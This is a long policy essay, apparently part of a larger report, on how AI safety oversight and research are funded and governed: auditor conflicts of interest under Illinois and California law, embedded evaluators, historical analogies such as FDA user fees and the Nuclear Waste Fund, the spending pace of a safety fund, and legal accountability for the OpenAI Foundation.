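The companies could afford a levy of half a percent. It would have added about 15 percent to Anthropic's third-quarter operating loss and less than 0.5 percent to OpenAI's. Customers would probably pay part of it through higher prices. Public oversight needs little money compared with the industry's current revenue, so the lack of profits is not a good reason to wait.

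### Who chooses and pays the checkers now

No current American arrangement for checking AI developers works like this. In each one the developer picks its own checker.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the checker | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois audits, from 2028 | The developer | The developer |
| California's registered auditors, from 2029 | The company being audited | Usually the company being audited |
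| Evaluators embedded at Anthropic | Anthropic | Donors, in METR's case |
| Evaluators embedded at OpenAI | OpenAI | Donors, in METR's case |
| White House accord | Each company that signed | Left open |

Illinois has the strictest law. From 2028, it requires developers that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Under an earlier text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer could pay the auditor but could not tie the payment to the findings, and neither could have a financial interest in the other. These rules prevent outright bribery, but an auditor that wants to be rehired the next year still has a reason to be lenient.

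The audit also covers only compliance with the law, which mostly means whether a developer has written and followed its own safety plan. A developer that skips the audit can be fined up to $1 million, or up to $3 million (about 23 minutes of Anthropic's revenue) for a repeat violation.

Illinois funds its own supervision separately, through a law that lets the state's emergency management agency divide the cost of running it among the large developers. Under the earlier text, the agency estimates the year's cost, adds any shortfall from previous years and charges each developer its share. This is a good way to fund a regulator because its income rises and falls with the cost of its work. But the text does not specify whether the shares are equal or depend on size. If the law cost $10 million a year to run and eight developers paid equally, each would owe $1.25 million. That is 0.25 percent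 of revenue for a company just above the threshold and about 0.002 percent for Anthropic.

From 2029, California will instead charge the auditors. Under the law reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone who audits an AI system for compliance with state law must register with the state and pay an annual fee, which cannot exceed the reasonable cost of running the registry. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) relayed an estimate that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If fees covered all of that and 100 auditors registered, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000. An accounting firm could easily afford that, but the fee could keep out a small nonprofit.

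Under the California law, reasonable pay from the audited company is not in itself a conflict of interest. Auditors may not check their own work or seek a job with the company during the audit. An earlier draft also barred them from joining the company for 12 months after the audit, but the final text dropped this. A companion law, SB 813, sets out how outside organisations can verify that AI systems comply with state law, as CIO Dive reports.

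### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei promised to give outside evaluators lasting access to Anthropic, similar to an employee's, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started receiving this access. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. It says evaluators should own no shares in Anthropic and not depend on it financially or operationally.

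METR meets the financial part of this test better than an ordinary auditor would. It raised $71 million in six months and says it takes no money from the companies it evaluates or their staff, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR*. But it relies on those companies for model access and the tokens it uses in testing. Accenture has a weaker claim to independence because it is also Anthropic's business partner, helping clients use Claude.

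Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and close social ties to the industry, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. METR discloses that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot send its supervisors away. Anthropic's power to remove METR seems a bigger weakness than the social ties, and donors can't fix it by paying METR's salaries.

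In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 research organisations that has called for "meaningfully independent" evaluators. He finds that many of its members share board members, former AI company staff and donors from effective altruism. He also notes that the Forum's model borrows from the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission employs those inspectors and recovers nearly all its costs from the companies it licenses, so plant owners in effect pay for inspectors they do not choose.

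OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the agreements give less access than Altman promised. Evaluators also need staff who feel free to talk to them. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that in the autumn OpenAI fired three employees for what it called mishandling sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

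The White House accord of September 2026 requires even less. It is voluntary, and it encourages the companies that signed it to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". CNBC reported in October that nobody had settled how to fund these auditors and evaluators, how much access they would have or whom they would report to.

### What drug companies' fees did to drug review

The United States has charged drug companies for reviewing their products since 1992, when Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then had too few staff to review new drugs quickly. Companies agreed to pay fees, and in return the agency agreed to meet review deadlines. An application that includes clinical data cost about $4.7 million to file in the 2026 budget year, and fees now pay for well over half of the agency's work on human drugs.

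The fees sped up approvals, as the companies wanted. The median approval time for standard drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001, according to a 2002 report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. The law also requires Congress to maintain a minimum level of ordinary funding for drug review, so that legislators cannot simply replace taxpayers' money with the fees.

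The effect on safety is harder to judge. The same report found that the FDA later withdrew a larger share of the drugs approved after the fees began than of those approved before, but the size of the difference depended on the years compared. A 2008 study by Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely than others to be withdrawn later or to need serious new warnings, which suggests that reviewers had rushed. FDA staff disputed the data and the result, and the researchers made corrections but defended their main finding.

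Tomas Philipson and colleagues, also in 2008, estimated that faster approval saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that at most about 56,000 were lost to unsafe drugs. Even if reviewers did make more mistakes, patients probably gained overall. The same may not be true of AI, because people who are already ill can die waiting for a drug, while delaying a new AI model by a few months would usually do less harm. Mistakenly approving a dangerous model could also do much more harm than approving one bad drug.

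The terms of the fees influenced the FDA more clearly than the payments themselves did. The agency negotiates its goals with the industry every five years, and many of those goals are deadlines. Until 2002, it could not spend the fees on monitoring drugs already on sale. An AI regulator funded only by fees for reviewing new releases would likewise have no money to monitor models already released, or to check models still in development, such as those that attacked Hugging Face.

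### The Nuclear Waste Fund

Money from a levy can also go unspent. Under a 1982 law, American nuclear power companies paid $1 per megawatt-hour, half of Valenti's proposed charge, toward a permanent store for their waste. The government promised to start collecting the waste in 1998 and still has not. The fees went into the Nuclear Waste Fund, which holds more than $40 billion, including interest.

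The fees were steady, usually about $750 million a year, but the Department of Energy could spend them only when Congress approved the money in its yearly budget. Under the budget rules, the fees automatically reduced the deficit, while spending on the store counted against the limits for ordinary programmes. To spend the fund's money, legislators therefore had to cut the same amount from something else, even though power companies and their customers had already paid for the store.

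Politics also stalled the project. Nevada fought the plan to put the store at Yucca Mountain, a dispute no spending rule could have settled, and the Obama administration abandoned the site in 2010. Power companies kept paying the fee until 2014, when the government cut it to zero under a court order. Taxpayers have since paid the companies more than $10 billion in damages for the missed deadline.

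California's auditor registry has a milder version of the same weakness, because the state can spend the registration fees only after the legislature approves the spending. This may not matter much for the registry, since the sums are small and the work is uncontroversial, but it would matter far more for a fund that paid people to investigate powerful companies.

### Do fees capture the regulator?

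Regulatory capture happens when a regulator serves the industry it is supposed to control. Fees make this most likely when a company can take its money elsewhere. The Office of Thrift Supervision, an American banking regulator, was funded by fees from the savings banks it supervised. Lenders could switch regulators by changing their legal form, and the mortgage lender Countrywide switched to the agency in 2007. Washington Mutual, the largest bank the agency supervised, supplied 12 to 15 percent of its income. A Senate investigation found that examiners had identified more than 500 serious problems at Washington Mutual over five years, but that the agency had seldom forced the bank to fix them. The bank failed in 2008, and Congress abolished the agency. The fees may not have caused the leniency, since other regulators also missed the crisis, but they gave the agency a reason to please the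 bank that paid it the most.

Drug companies cannot choose who reviews their products, because they need the FDA's approval to sell in the United States, but AI developers can choose their auditor in Illinois.

A second worry is that big companies welcome regulation because it burdens smaller rivals. Amodei has replied that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow down leading developers and exempt small ones (Fortune, 2026). This worry is a reason to set fees in proportion to revenue and to exempt companies below a threshold.

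A revenue charge carries its own risk if the regulator keeps whatever the charge raises. In the example above, Anthropic would supply 63 percent of the budget. If the regulator stopped an Anthropic release and the company's revenue fell by 10 percent, the regulator would lose $34 million a year. A fixed formula avoids this by setting the regulator's budget first and then dividing the bill among the companies. The budget could be adjusted each year for inflation and the number of models. When one company's revenue falls, the others pay slightly more and the budget stays the same.

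The best evidence on pooled payment and assigned auditors comes from Gujarat, India, where factories had long hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment with 473 factories there and published the results in 2013. For about half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid the auditors a fixed rate from a central pool and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports. Auditors under this system were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution.

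The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each one contributed. AI audits are also harder to repeat than smoke measurements, and few organisations can do them well, so random assignment might send a developer an examiner without the right skills. A regulator could still choose evaluators from a short list of qualified ones and rotate them. Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* would let either a government agency or private bodies that the government authorises and inspects do the testing. Anthropic's summary of its proposals, which accompanied the essay and has the same title, would have developers engage the evaluators themselves. It also says that governments and industry should set standards for evaluators and make sure they have enough money, but doesn't say how to divide the cost.

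Letting a regulator spend fees without a yearly vote would prevent the deadlock that trapped the nuclear money. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which protects American borrowers, draws its budget from the Federal Reserve up to a legal limit. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 2024, but Congress cut the limit by almost half the next year. This kind of authority therefore protects a regulator from neglect and budget disputes, but a hostile majority can still take the money away.

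Illinois could adopt most of these remedies with modest changes. Its agency can already collect a shared fee from the large developers. If legislators added audit costs to that fee and let the agency assign the auditors, developers would pay roughly what they will pay anyway but could no longer replace an auditor whose report they disliked.

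## How large should a safety fund be, and how fast should it spend?

A levy brings in new money every year, but a fund that owns shares must decide how much to spend now and how much to keep. The right pace depends on how much useful safety work there is to pay for and on whether the fund can turn its shares into cash.

### What the world spends now

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) is probably the most complete public count of outside funding. Its estimates for 13 funders total about $566 million in 2025 and $1.85 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the 2026 total. Its commitments to technical safety, security and building the field rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and were on track to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

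The increase comes mostly from existing funders. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) noted that AI's new prominence had not yet brought in much money from new donors, apart from the OpenAI Foundation.

The total is rough. Some money is counted twice because funders give through one another. The $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation is a guess, and the $100 million for Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, is an upper limit on its giving to all causes, including animal welfare. The total also leaves out governments and the developers' own research, which may be as large as everything else. By the rough estimate given earlier, Anthropic's safety research uses about $1.7 billion of computing power a year. Adding that and the $90 million budget of Britain's AI Security Institute brings the total to about $3.6 billion. This still excludes salaries at Anthropic and all safety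 research at the other developers.

Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) forecasts more than $1 trillion in AI spending for the year, so outside safety funding equals less than 0.2 percent of that total. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found a similar imbalance in spending on resilience, the broader work of helping society withstand harm from AI.

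### How much more could the field use?

American agencies value preventing one death at roughly $10 million, so removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than the country produces per head in a year. Using this valuation, Stanford economist Charles Jones estimates that society should be willing to spend 1 to 8 percent of American GDP annually on AI safety, according to Impatient_Longtermist (2025), in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (an OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten). Even 1 percent is about $290 billion, nearly 160 times the outside funding expected in 2026.

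That is an estimate of what lower risk would be worth if money could buy it. It doesn't show what the next billion dollars would achieve, and Jones told Gilson (2026) that he could not name the exact right amount.

The supply of people is a tighter limit on spending. By a rough count, 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025. Outside funding for 2026 would come to $1.7 million for each of them, so a large share of it has to pay for new staff, new organisations and computing power.

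A fund also needs staff to choose its grants, and Coefficient says staff time is its main constraint. Its recruiting post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* predicts that a new hire would give out more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Without the hire, the post says, the money usually sits in an account for another year. Manifund counts 43 Coefficient grant staff on AI teams, or one for every $23 million of the planned $1 billion. At that rate, a fund giving $8 billion a year would need about 350 grantmakers.

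One commenter on the post doubted that reviewers were the constraint. He named five organisations he thought could use another $10 million well, and pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the investor Jaan Tallinn finances, hires part-time evaluators who allocate millions of dollars after a month or two of work. The author replied that some groups with a funding gap want a donor other than Coefficient, some fall below its standard and others are waiting in its queue. He added that finding someone to found a new organisation takes much longer than judging an application.

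Other funders' results support both of them. Twelve part-time evaluators helped the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommend $63 million in its main 2026 round, more than twice the most it had expected. The initiative grantmaking.ai received 581 applications and its reviewers endorsed 91, but it had money for only 33, so good small projects are going unfunded. However, funding the other 58 at the average grant of about $30,000 would have cost less than $2 million. Spending billions takes large new institutions, such as Resolution, an alignment research group to which Coefficient gave $160 million, its largest AI safety grant.

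A fund can spend money faster on computing power than on hiring. Coefficient now encourages grantees to ask for bigger computing budgets, and renting the equivalent of 1 percent of Anthropic's computing power would cost about $560 million a year. The limit on spending then becomes how many experiments researchers can design and interpret.

If the field could double its useful spending every year from $1.85 billion in 2026, it would spend $3.7 billion in 2027, $7.4 billion in 2028 and $14.8 billion in 2029. Outside funding more than tripled in 2026, so doubling is possible for a while, but expecting it several years in a row would be optimistic unless AI takes over much of the research.

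### What a given fortune can pay

If a fund earns a return *r* and spends a share *p* of its assets each year, next year's assets will equal this year's times (1 + *r* − *p*). If both rates are 5 percent, the fund's assets stay the same, though inflation reduces what they can buy.

A fund can instead plan a spend-down, which uses up the money by a set date. If it starts with *V*, earns an annual return of *r*, and pays the same amount at the end of each of *T* years, the yearly payment is *V* × *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)⁻ᵀ). At a 5 percent return, the OpenAI Foundation's $167 billion would pay about $21.6 billion a year for ten years.

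| Assets at the start | Yearly grants at a 5% payout | Yearly grants in a ten-year spend-down |
|---|---|---|
| $167 billion | $8.35 billion | $21.6 billion |
| $83.5 billion, after a 50% fall | $4.18 billion | $10.8 billion |
| $140.2 billion, without the rights to future shares | $7.0 billion | $18.2 billion |

All these sums assume the fund can sell its shares at the stated price. The last row is more realistic for the Foundation, which probably cannot collect on its rights to more shares before 2040.

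A fall in value does more damage to a fund that has promised fixed payments. If it kept paying $21.6 billion a year after losing half its assets, it would run out of money in the fifth year instead of the tenth. Paying 5 percent of its current value each year would keep it from ever running out, but the same loss would halve its grants.

The same formula gives the size of fund needed for a given level of spending. Paying $2 billion a year, enough to double outside funding for safety, takes $40 billion to sustain forever, or $15.4 billion to sustain for ten years. A fund that gave $1 billion in its first year and raised its grants by 30 percent annually, so that the field had time to grow, would need about $30 billion to last a decade. Each amount is less than 15 percent of the Foundation's $275 billion stake.

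### Turning shares into cash

Until OpenAI goes public, the Foundation has to find private buyers for its shares. To spend down over ten years, it would need to raise more from them each year than OpenAI was seeking for itself. OpenAI hoped to raise up to $20 billion in late 2026, after cutting its target from $30 billion because investors were less interested than it expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

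A stock market listing would help, but not at once. Insiders normally agree to a lock-up, a period after the listing in which they cannot sell. Anthropic's lock-up ends in stages. Employees could sell up to 10 percent of their shares on the first day. Another 303 million shares, worth about $25 billion, become available on 15 December 2026, and about 3 billion more by 17 May 2027. The founders and other holders of more than 0.5 percent face restrictions for up to 365 days, according to *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), an article on a German stock market site. If OpenAI listed in the first half of 2027 on similar terms, the Foundation might not be free to sell most of its stake until 2028.

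Even then, a seller may not be able to act quickly. After two early opportunities to sell, most Anthropic employees must set the number of shares, price and date of each sale at least 30 days in advance, and for many the minimum is 60 days, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. Charities expecting gifts from those sales will also have to wait, unless the employees donate the shares instead of selling them.

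Large sales can also push the price down. Anthropic's prospectus warns that even the expectation of insider sales could do so, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*. The day after the listing, Anthropic's shares fell as much as 10 percent before the market opened. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* attributed the fall to fear of insider selling, though other technology shares were also falling. Four days later, Anthropic's shares dropped below the $83 offer price.

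A fund with a very large holding has the most to lose if investors take its sales as a bad sign. Suppose the OpenAI Foundation sold $10 billion of its $275 billion stake, and investors responded by valuing OpenAI 5 percent lower. The remaining $265 billion stake would lose about $13 billion in value, more than the sale raised.

Dilution can also shrink a fund, but more slowly. Selling new shares at a fair price doesn't change the value of the old ones, but shares that employees receive as pay bring in no cash. If employees and others claimed all the Anthropic shares they may still claim, a 1 percent holding would shrink to about 0.72 percent.

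These limits rule out spending a fortune this size quickly, but they constrain spending on safety research much less. Selling $2 billion of shares a year would take less than 1 percent of the Foundation's stake, and OpenAI found buyers for $11 billion of new shares in November alone.

### Selling shares without giving up control

The Foundation could sell ordinary shares and keep its Class N power to appoint OpenAI's directors, though it would have fewer votes to protect them from removal. It would also give up part of any future growth in the shares' value. But selling would let it spread its money across bonds and many companies in different countries, so one bad year at OpenAI would not determine how much it could give.

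Selling shares would also reduce the Foundation's conflict of interest as both an owner and an overseer of OpenAI. If it sold half its stake, it would lose half as much whenever a delayed release lowered OpenAI's value.

Coefficient has gone further with much smaller holdings. Manifund reports that Coefficient said in October 2026 that when it invests in AI or biosecurity companies, it will by default give the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that its policy grants do not depend on the companies' success. The OpenAI Foundation could not do the same without giving away most of the money it has for safety, but it could sell its shares gradually on a published schedule. Investors would then have less reason to read each sale as a warning about the company.

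### The case for spending early and the case for waiting

Philanthropists have argued for a century about how fast to spend. Julius Rosenwald, who made his fortune at the retailer Sears, Roebuck, distrusted permanent endowments and told his fund to spend everything within 25 years of his death. It closed in 1948, 16 years after he died. The economist Philip Trammell argues instead that donors who are more patient than most people should invest much of their money and give later. A fund that earns 5 percent a year doubles in about 14 years if it spends nothing.

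If $1 grows to $1.10 in two years, waiting is worthwhile only if a dollar spent then does at least 91 percent as much good as a dollar spent now. Coefficient thinks it will do less, because organisations need time to hire and plan. It also expects a wave of new donors, whose money could make funding less scarce by then.

A safety fund that waits to spend its money also risks spending it too late. Christiano estimates a 15 percent risk of losing control of AI within three years. If that estimate is correct, the risk would cancel out a 5 percent annual return. The fund would grow by 16 percent over those years, but with a 15 percent chance that the money came too late, its expected value would be slightly lower than at the start. AI shares may return more than 5 percent, but this calculation also leaves out any advantage of early research.

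The advantage of spending early could be large. In Gan's model, giving safety a constant share of about 15 percent of a developer's computing power leaves a 58 percent chance of catastrophe. Starting with more than a third and reducing the share later lowers that chance to 51 percent. In the model, setting aside a given share early diverts less computing power because the developer has less of it then, and the early research reduces risk for almost the whole dangerous period.

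A fund also has good reasons to save some of its money. Nobody yet knows which kinds of research will work best, and stronger AI could make each hour of research more productive. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) weighs these effects by asking when a developer should pause to do safety research. Knowledge from an early pause protects against dangers for longer, but some of it goes out of date before the later models arrive. If the developer waits, better AI can help produce knowledge that is more up to date for those models, but it comes too late for the dangers in between.

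In one of the paper's scenarios, a 12-month pause that starts when AI can take over a developer's programming cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent, and no later start does better. The paper studies pauses rather than grants, and its numbers depend on untested assumptions about research. But it suggests that a fund should have money ready for a particular stage of AI development, which may arrive well before a date set by a 20-year endowment plan.

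In 2022, Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer modelled spending by funders concerned about AI risk. They tentatively concluded that these funders should together spend at least 5 percent of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35 percent.

The best spending rate depends on the size of the fund. A $5 billion fund could spend everything in five years, at about $1.2 billion a year, and the field could probably use the money. The OpenAI Foundation could not sensibly put even 5 percent of its wealth into safety research next year. It could commit now to grants that rise as fast as good researchers and projects appear, and spend more on its other causes in the meantime.

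### Do AI shares insure a safety fund?

Keeping AI shares could help a safety fund because they may pay best when the fund most needs money. Mission hedging means investing in something that does well when the problem a charity works on gets worse. For example, a climate charity might hold oil shares. The economist Brigitte Roth Tran showed in 2019 that, under fairly weak assumptions, a charity whose grants do more good as the problem worsens should own more shares in such companies than an ordinary investor would.

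Suppose a fund has $100 billion to invest. AI shares are equally likely to double or to halve, while a diversified portfolio grows to $125 billion either way, so both have an expected value of $125 billion. Suppose also that AI becomes dangerous only when its shares double, and that each dollar then does three times as much good. Holding AI shares produces an expected 0.5 × 200 × 3 + 0.5 × 50 = 325 units of good, compared with 250 for the diversified portfolio, which makes the fund 30 percent more effective.

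If the danger instead comes when the shares halve, the AI shares are worth 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 50 × 3 = 175 units, 30 percent less than the diversified portfolio. Mission hedging therefore works in this example only if danger is more likely when share prices rise than when they fall.

Whether an ordinary crash in AI shares leaves the fund short of money depends on the cause. If shares fall because AI progress has stalled, the fund loses money at a time when it needs less. But shares may also fall because investors had overpaid or interest rates rose, while the models stay just as capable. Developers short of cash might then cut their own safety research, and a fund invested mostly in AI shares would have too little money to replace it.

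A safety scandal might hurt one developer and help its rivals. A fund that owned shares in all the developers would lose little, but the OpenAI Foundation holds shares only in OpenAI. If Anthropic or Google overtook OpenAI, AI could advance quickly while the Foundation's shares fell, so its stake is a poor hedge against AI progress in general.

A serious accident is the worst case for the fund. Within weeks, the public would want investigations, better monitoring and perhaps emergency research. At the same time, lawsuits and new restrictions would cut the value of the company responsible and probably of the whole industry, so the fund would have to sell its holdings at low prices or delay its spending.

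Even without an accident, the hedge may not be worth its cost. *Philanthropists probably shouldn't mission hedge AI progress* compares it with a diversified portfolio that uses borrowed money to raise returns. Mission hedging did worse under most sets of assumptions. A fund gains even less from a boom if the field does not yet have enough good projects to use the extra money.

Hauke Hillebrandt's 2018 essay *A generalized strategy of mission hedging* is more favourable. In the discussion below it, a defender of the idea says the main practical questions are whether a suitable hedge exists and whether the donor is certain enough of the cause to tie money to it. A dedicated safety fund easily meets the second condition, but AI shares are a suitable hedge only for dangers that arrive while investors are still optimistic.

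A fund could keep some AI shares for that case and hold several years of planned grants in cash and government bonds for the others. The OpenAI Foundation has begun to approve $1 billion a year for all its causes. At that rate, a three-year reserve would take $3 billion, about 1 percent of the foundation's stake in OpenAI.

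## Who can hold a private fund to account?

Nothing requires the OpenAI Foundation to keep such a reserve or to spend any particular sum on safety. If its directors neglected the mission, someone would have to take them to court, but because the mission is to benefit "all of humanity", no particular person has an obvious right to sue.

### Who may go to court

A family trust has named beneficiaries, and any of them can sue a careless trustee. A charity serves a broad public, so American law leaves enforcement mainly to state attorneys general. The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise the OpenAI Foundation, because it is incorporated in Delaware and has its headquarters and assets in California. The Foundation also exists to serve people in Jakarta, but they have no official of their own to complain to.

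The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can tax insiders who take too much from a charity and can withdraw the charity's tax exemption. It rarely judges how well a charity pursues its mission. In its 2016 application for exemption, OpenAI said it had no plans for joint ventures with companies or for commercial products, according to TRT World's *Nonprofit OpenAI's growth raises questions about charitable compliance*. OpenAI later pursued both. Charities may change their plans if they report the changes on their annual returns, and OpenAI reported its changes.

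A director can sometimes sue the rest of the board. California allows this, and its supreme court ruled in 2023 that a director who loses her seat during the case can continue it. The OpenAI Foundation is a Delaware corporation, so Kolter and Christiano, the two directors who serve only the Foundation, might not have the same right.

Donors usually lack standing, the legal right to bring a case, unless they reserved it when they made the gift or the gift created a trust for a specific purpose. Other outsiders are even less likely to have standing, but California's attorney general can let a private person sue in the state's name, at that person's cost and under the state's supervision.

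Limiting who can sue protects charities from lawsuits by anyone who dislikes a grant. But if the attorneys general don't act, probably nobody else will. A 2016 study by Cindy Lott and colleagues counted about 355 full-time staff overseeing charities across all states. Aprill and Chan Loui, in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, warn that depleted budgets will make it hard for regulators to intervene effectively.

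Public criticism is a weak substitute. Charity Navigator, which rates charities for donors, advises caution on its page *Openai Inc* because of California's investigation of OpenAI's restructuring. Such a warning could hurt a charity that depends on donations, but OpenAI's nonprofit receives almost none.

Critics also take a risk. *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2026) reports that during its litigation with Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had scrutinised the restructuring. It demanded internal messages about their organising and funding and looked for ties to Musk. Advocates called this intimidation. But the Foundation selected PICO California, a member of the coalition of critics, for a $450,000 grant with no unusual limits on its advocacy, and the group planned to stay in the coalition.

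### What the agreements let a state do

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) adds four tools to the state's ordinary powers over charities.

- **Notice.** The Foundation must give at least 21 days' warning before it consents to a change of control of the company, a change to the company's mission, a weakening of its Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of California. A notice that lacks material facts does not count.
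- **Meetings.** Members of the Foundation's mission and strategy committee must be available twice a year, and senior company staff every quarter.
- **Experts.** The attorney general can hire consultants to review those four kinds of change and charge the Foundation for reasonable costs.
- **A court.** The Superior Court in San Francisco hears disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

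Delaware obtained similar terms, apart from the notice of a move out of California.

The notice gives the state time to act but no veto. To stop a change, the attorney general would have to persuade a court, possibly within three weeks. The two states took about ten months to settle the recapitalization after OpenAI first proposed it publicly.

The right to reimbursed experts is also narrow and would not cover an investigation of the Hugging Face attack, because no notice was due. The memorandum sets no minimum payout, no share for safety and no fixed penalty for a breach, and it gives no outsider a right to enforce it. The Foundation could sell every ordinary share it owns without triggering the 21-day notice, as long as control of the company did not change.

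California could probably return to court if OpenAI's statements were false, because it relied on their accuracy and kept its other legal rights. But Not For Private Gain notes that nothing about the timing or content of the regular meetings is public. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the state is using the access it won.

The memorandum also reflects California's own interests. Its first commitment is to keep OpenAI's headquarters in the state, and its preamble praises the jobs and tax revenue the company brings. An elected attorney general has good reason to want these things, but they have little to do with benefiting humanity.

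### Why the 5 percent rule does not apply

Despite its name, the OpenAI Foundation is legally a public charity. Private foundations, which typically get their money from one family or company, face much stricter federal rules.

| | Private foundation | Public charity |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum payout | About 5% of investment assets a year | None |
| Business with insiders | Almost all banned, even at a fair price | Allowed at a fair price |
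| Holdings in one company | Normally up to 20% of the votes, counting insiders' shares | No general limit |

The IRS tells the two apart mainly by where a charity's income came from over the past five years. At least a third should normally come from the public, which includes governments, other public charities and ordinary donors. A large donor's gifts count toward that third only up to 2 percent of the charity's total support.

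OpenAI's nonprofit easily passed the public support test. Its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 lists about $7.7 million of public support out of $8.9 million in total, or 86.75 percent. The gifts that qualified it as a public charity were worth less than 0.01 percent of the $167 billion it had a year later.

Aprill, in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*, argues that the Foundation still qualifies as a public charity after the recapitalization. The public support test ignores increases in the value of its shares and profits from selling them, but counts dividends and interest. On the 2024 form's figures, an extra $14.2 million of dividends and interest over the five years covered would have pushed public support below a third. OpenAI could pay the Foundation that much with a dividend of half a cent per $100 of shares.

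Even the reserve suggested above could put the Foundation's public charity status at risk. If the Foundation put $3 billion into bonds at 4 percent interest, it would earn $120 million a year, or $600 million over five years. To keep its public support above a third, it would need about $300 million of qualifying public gifts over those five years. Charities with at least 10 percent public support can use a looser test, and lawyers may find other routes, but the Foundation's status is less secure than it appears from the 86.75 percent figure.

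Critics might welcome the change, since a 5 percent payout on a $275 billion stake would be nearly $14 billion a year. However, the limit on business holdings would probably force the Foundation to give up control of OpenAI, because the limit covers voting power and the Class N shares carry the sole power to appoint the company's directors. A private foundation normally has five years to reduce a holding that it did not buy. After that, it owes a tax of 10 percent of the excess, rising to 200 percent if it still does not comply.

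Reclassification would bring more grants but take away the Foundation's power to restrain the company. A better reform would put a minimum payout and a ban on insider deals into a binding agreement with the attorneys general, and leave the Class N shares as they are.

### What the tax form shows and hides

Charities must publish an annual return, Form 990, which lists their directors, pay, grants and finances. It helps people find out who received money, but it is much less useful for judging a charity whose main asset is a company.

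OpenAI's form for 2024 lists the nonprofit's total assets as $14.7 million, although investors had recently valued the company it controlled at $157 billion. The nonprofit's claim on OpenAI's future profits hardly appears on the form. An outside accountant had reviewed the accounts but not audited them.

The form also misses most of the conflicts of interest that matter. OpenAI answered no to the question of whether the charity did business with its directors or their companies. That answer can be accurate even though directors' companies buy from OpenAI, because those contracts are with the business, not the charity.

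The tax return can still reveal something by accident. Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* (2026) reports that a nonprofit scholar reading the 2024 return noticed OpenAI had dropped "safely" from its description of its mission. The change is a bad sign, but its legal effect is probably small because the memorandum ties the mission to the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, not its tax return.

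The form is also slow to become public. The return for 2025 came to public attention on 1 December 2026, so a grant made in January 2025 could have stayed off the public record for almost two years. According to WTOP News, Mittendorf, the accounting professor, also pointed out that these forms are poorly suited to showing how far OpenAI's activities serve its charitable mission.

### Musk v. Altman

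Elon Musk's lawsuit is the best-known attempt by a donor to enforce OpenAI's mission. Musk gave $38 million through an intermediary before leaving the board in 2018. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and he later accused Microsoft of helping them. He wanted up to $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and a reversal of the recapitalization.

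Musk argued that his gifts had created a trust for a specific purpose, which would give him the standing to sue that donors usually lack. The judge let the claim go to trial, so a donor in his position can get that far despite the general rule. But California's attorney general declined to join the case, saying he did not see how it served the public interest.

A nine-person jury in Oakland decided against Musk on 18 May 2026, finding after less than two hours that he had sued too late. The limit was three years for breach of trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. Musk said he had understood the extent of OpenAI's change only in 2023. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reports that the cut-off dates for his main claims were August 2021 and August 2022, and that the jury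 found any harm to him had come earlier.

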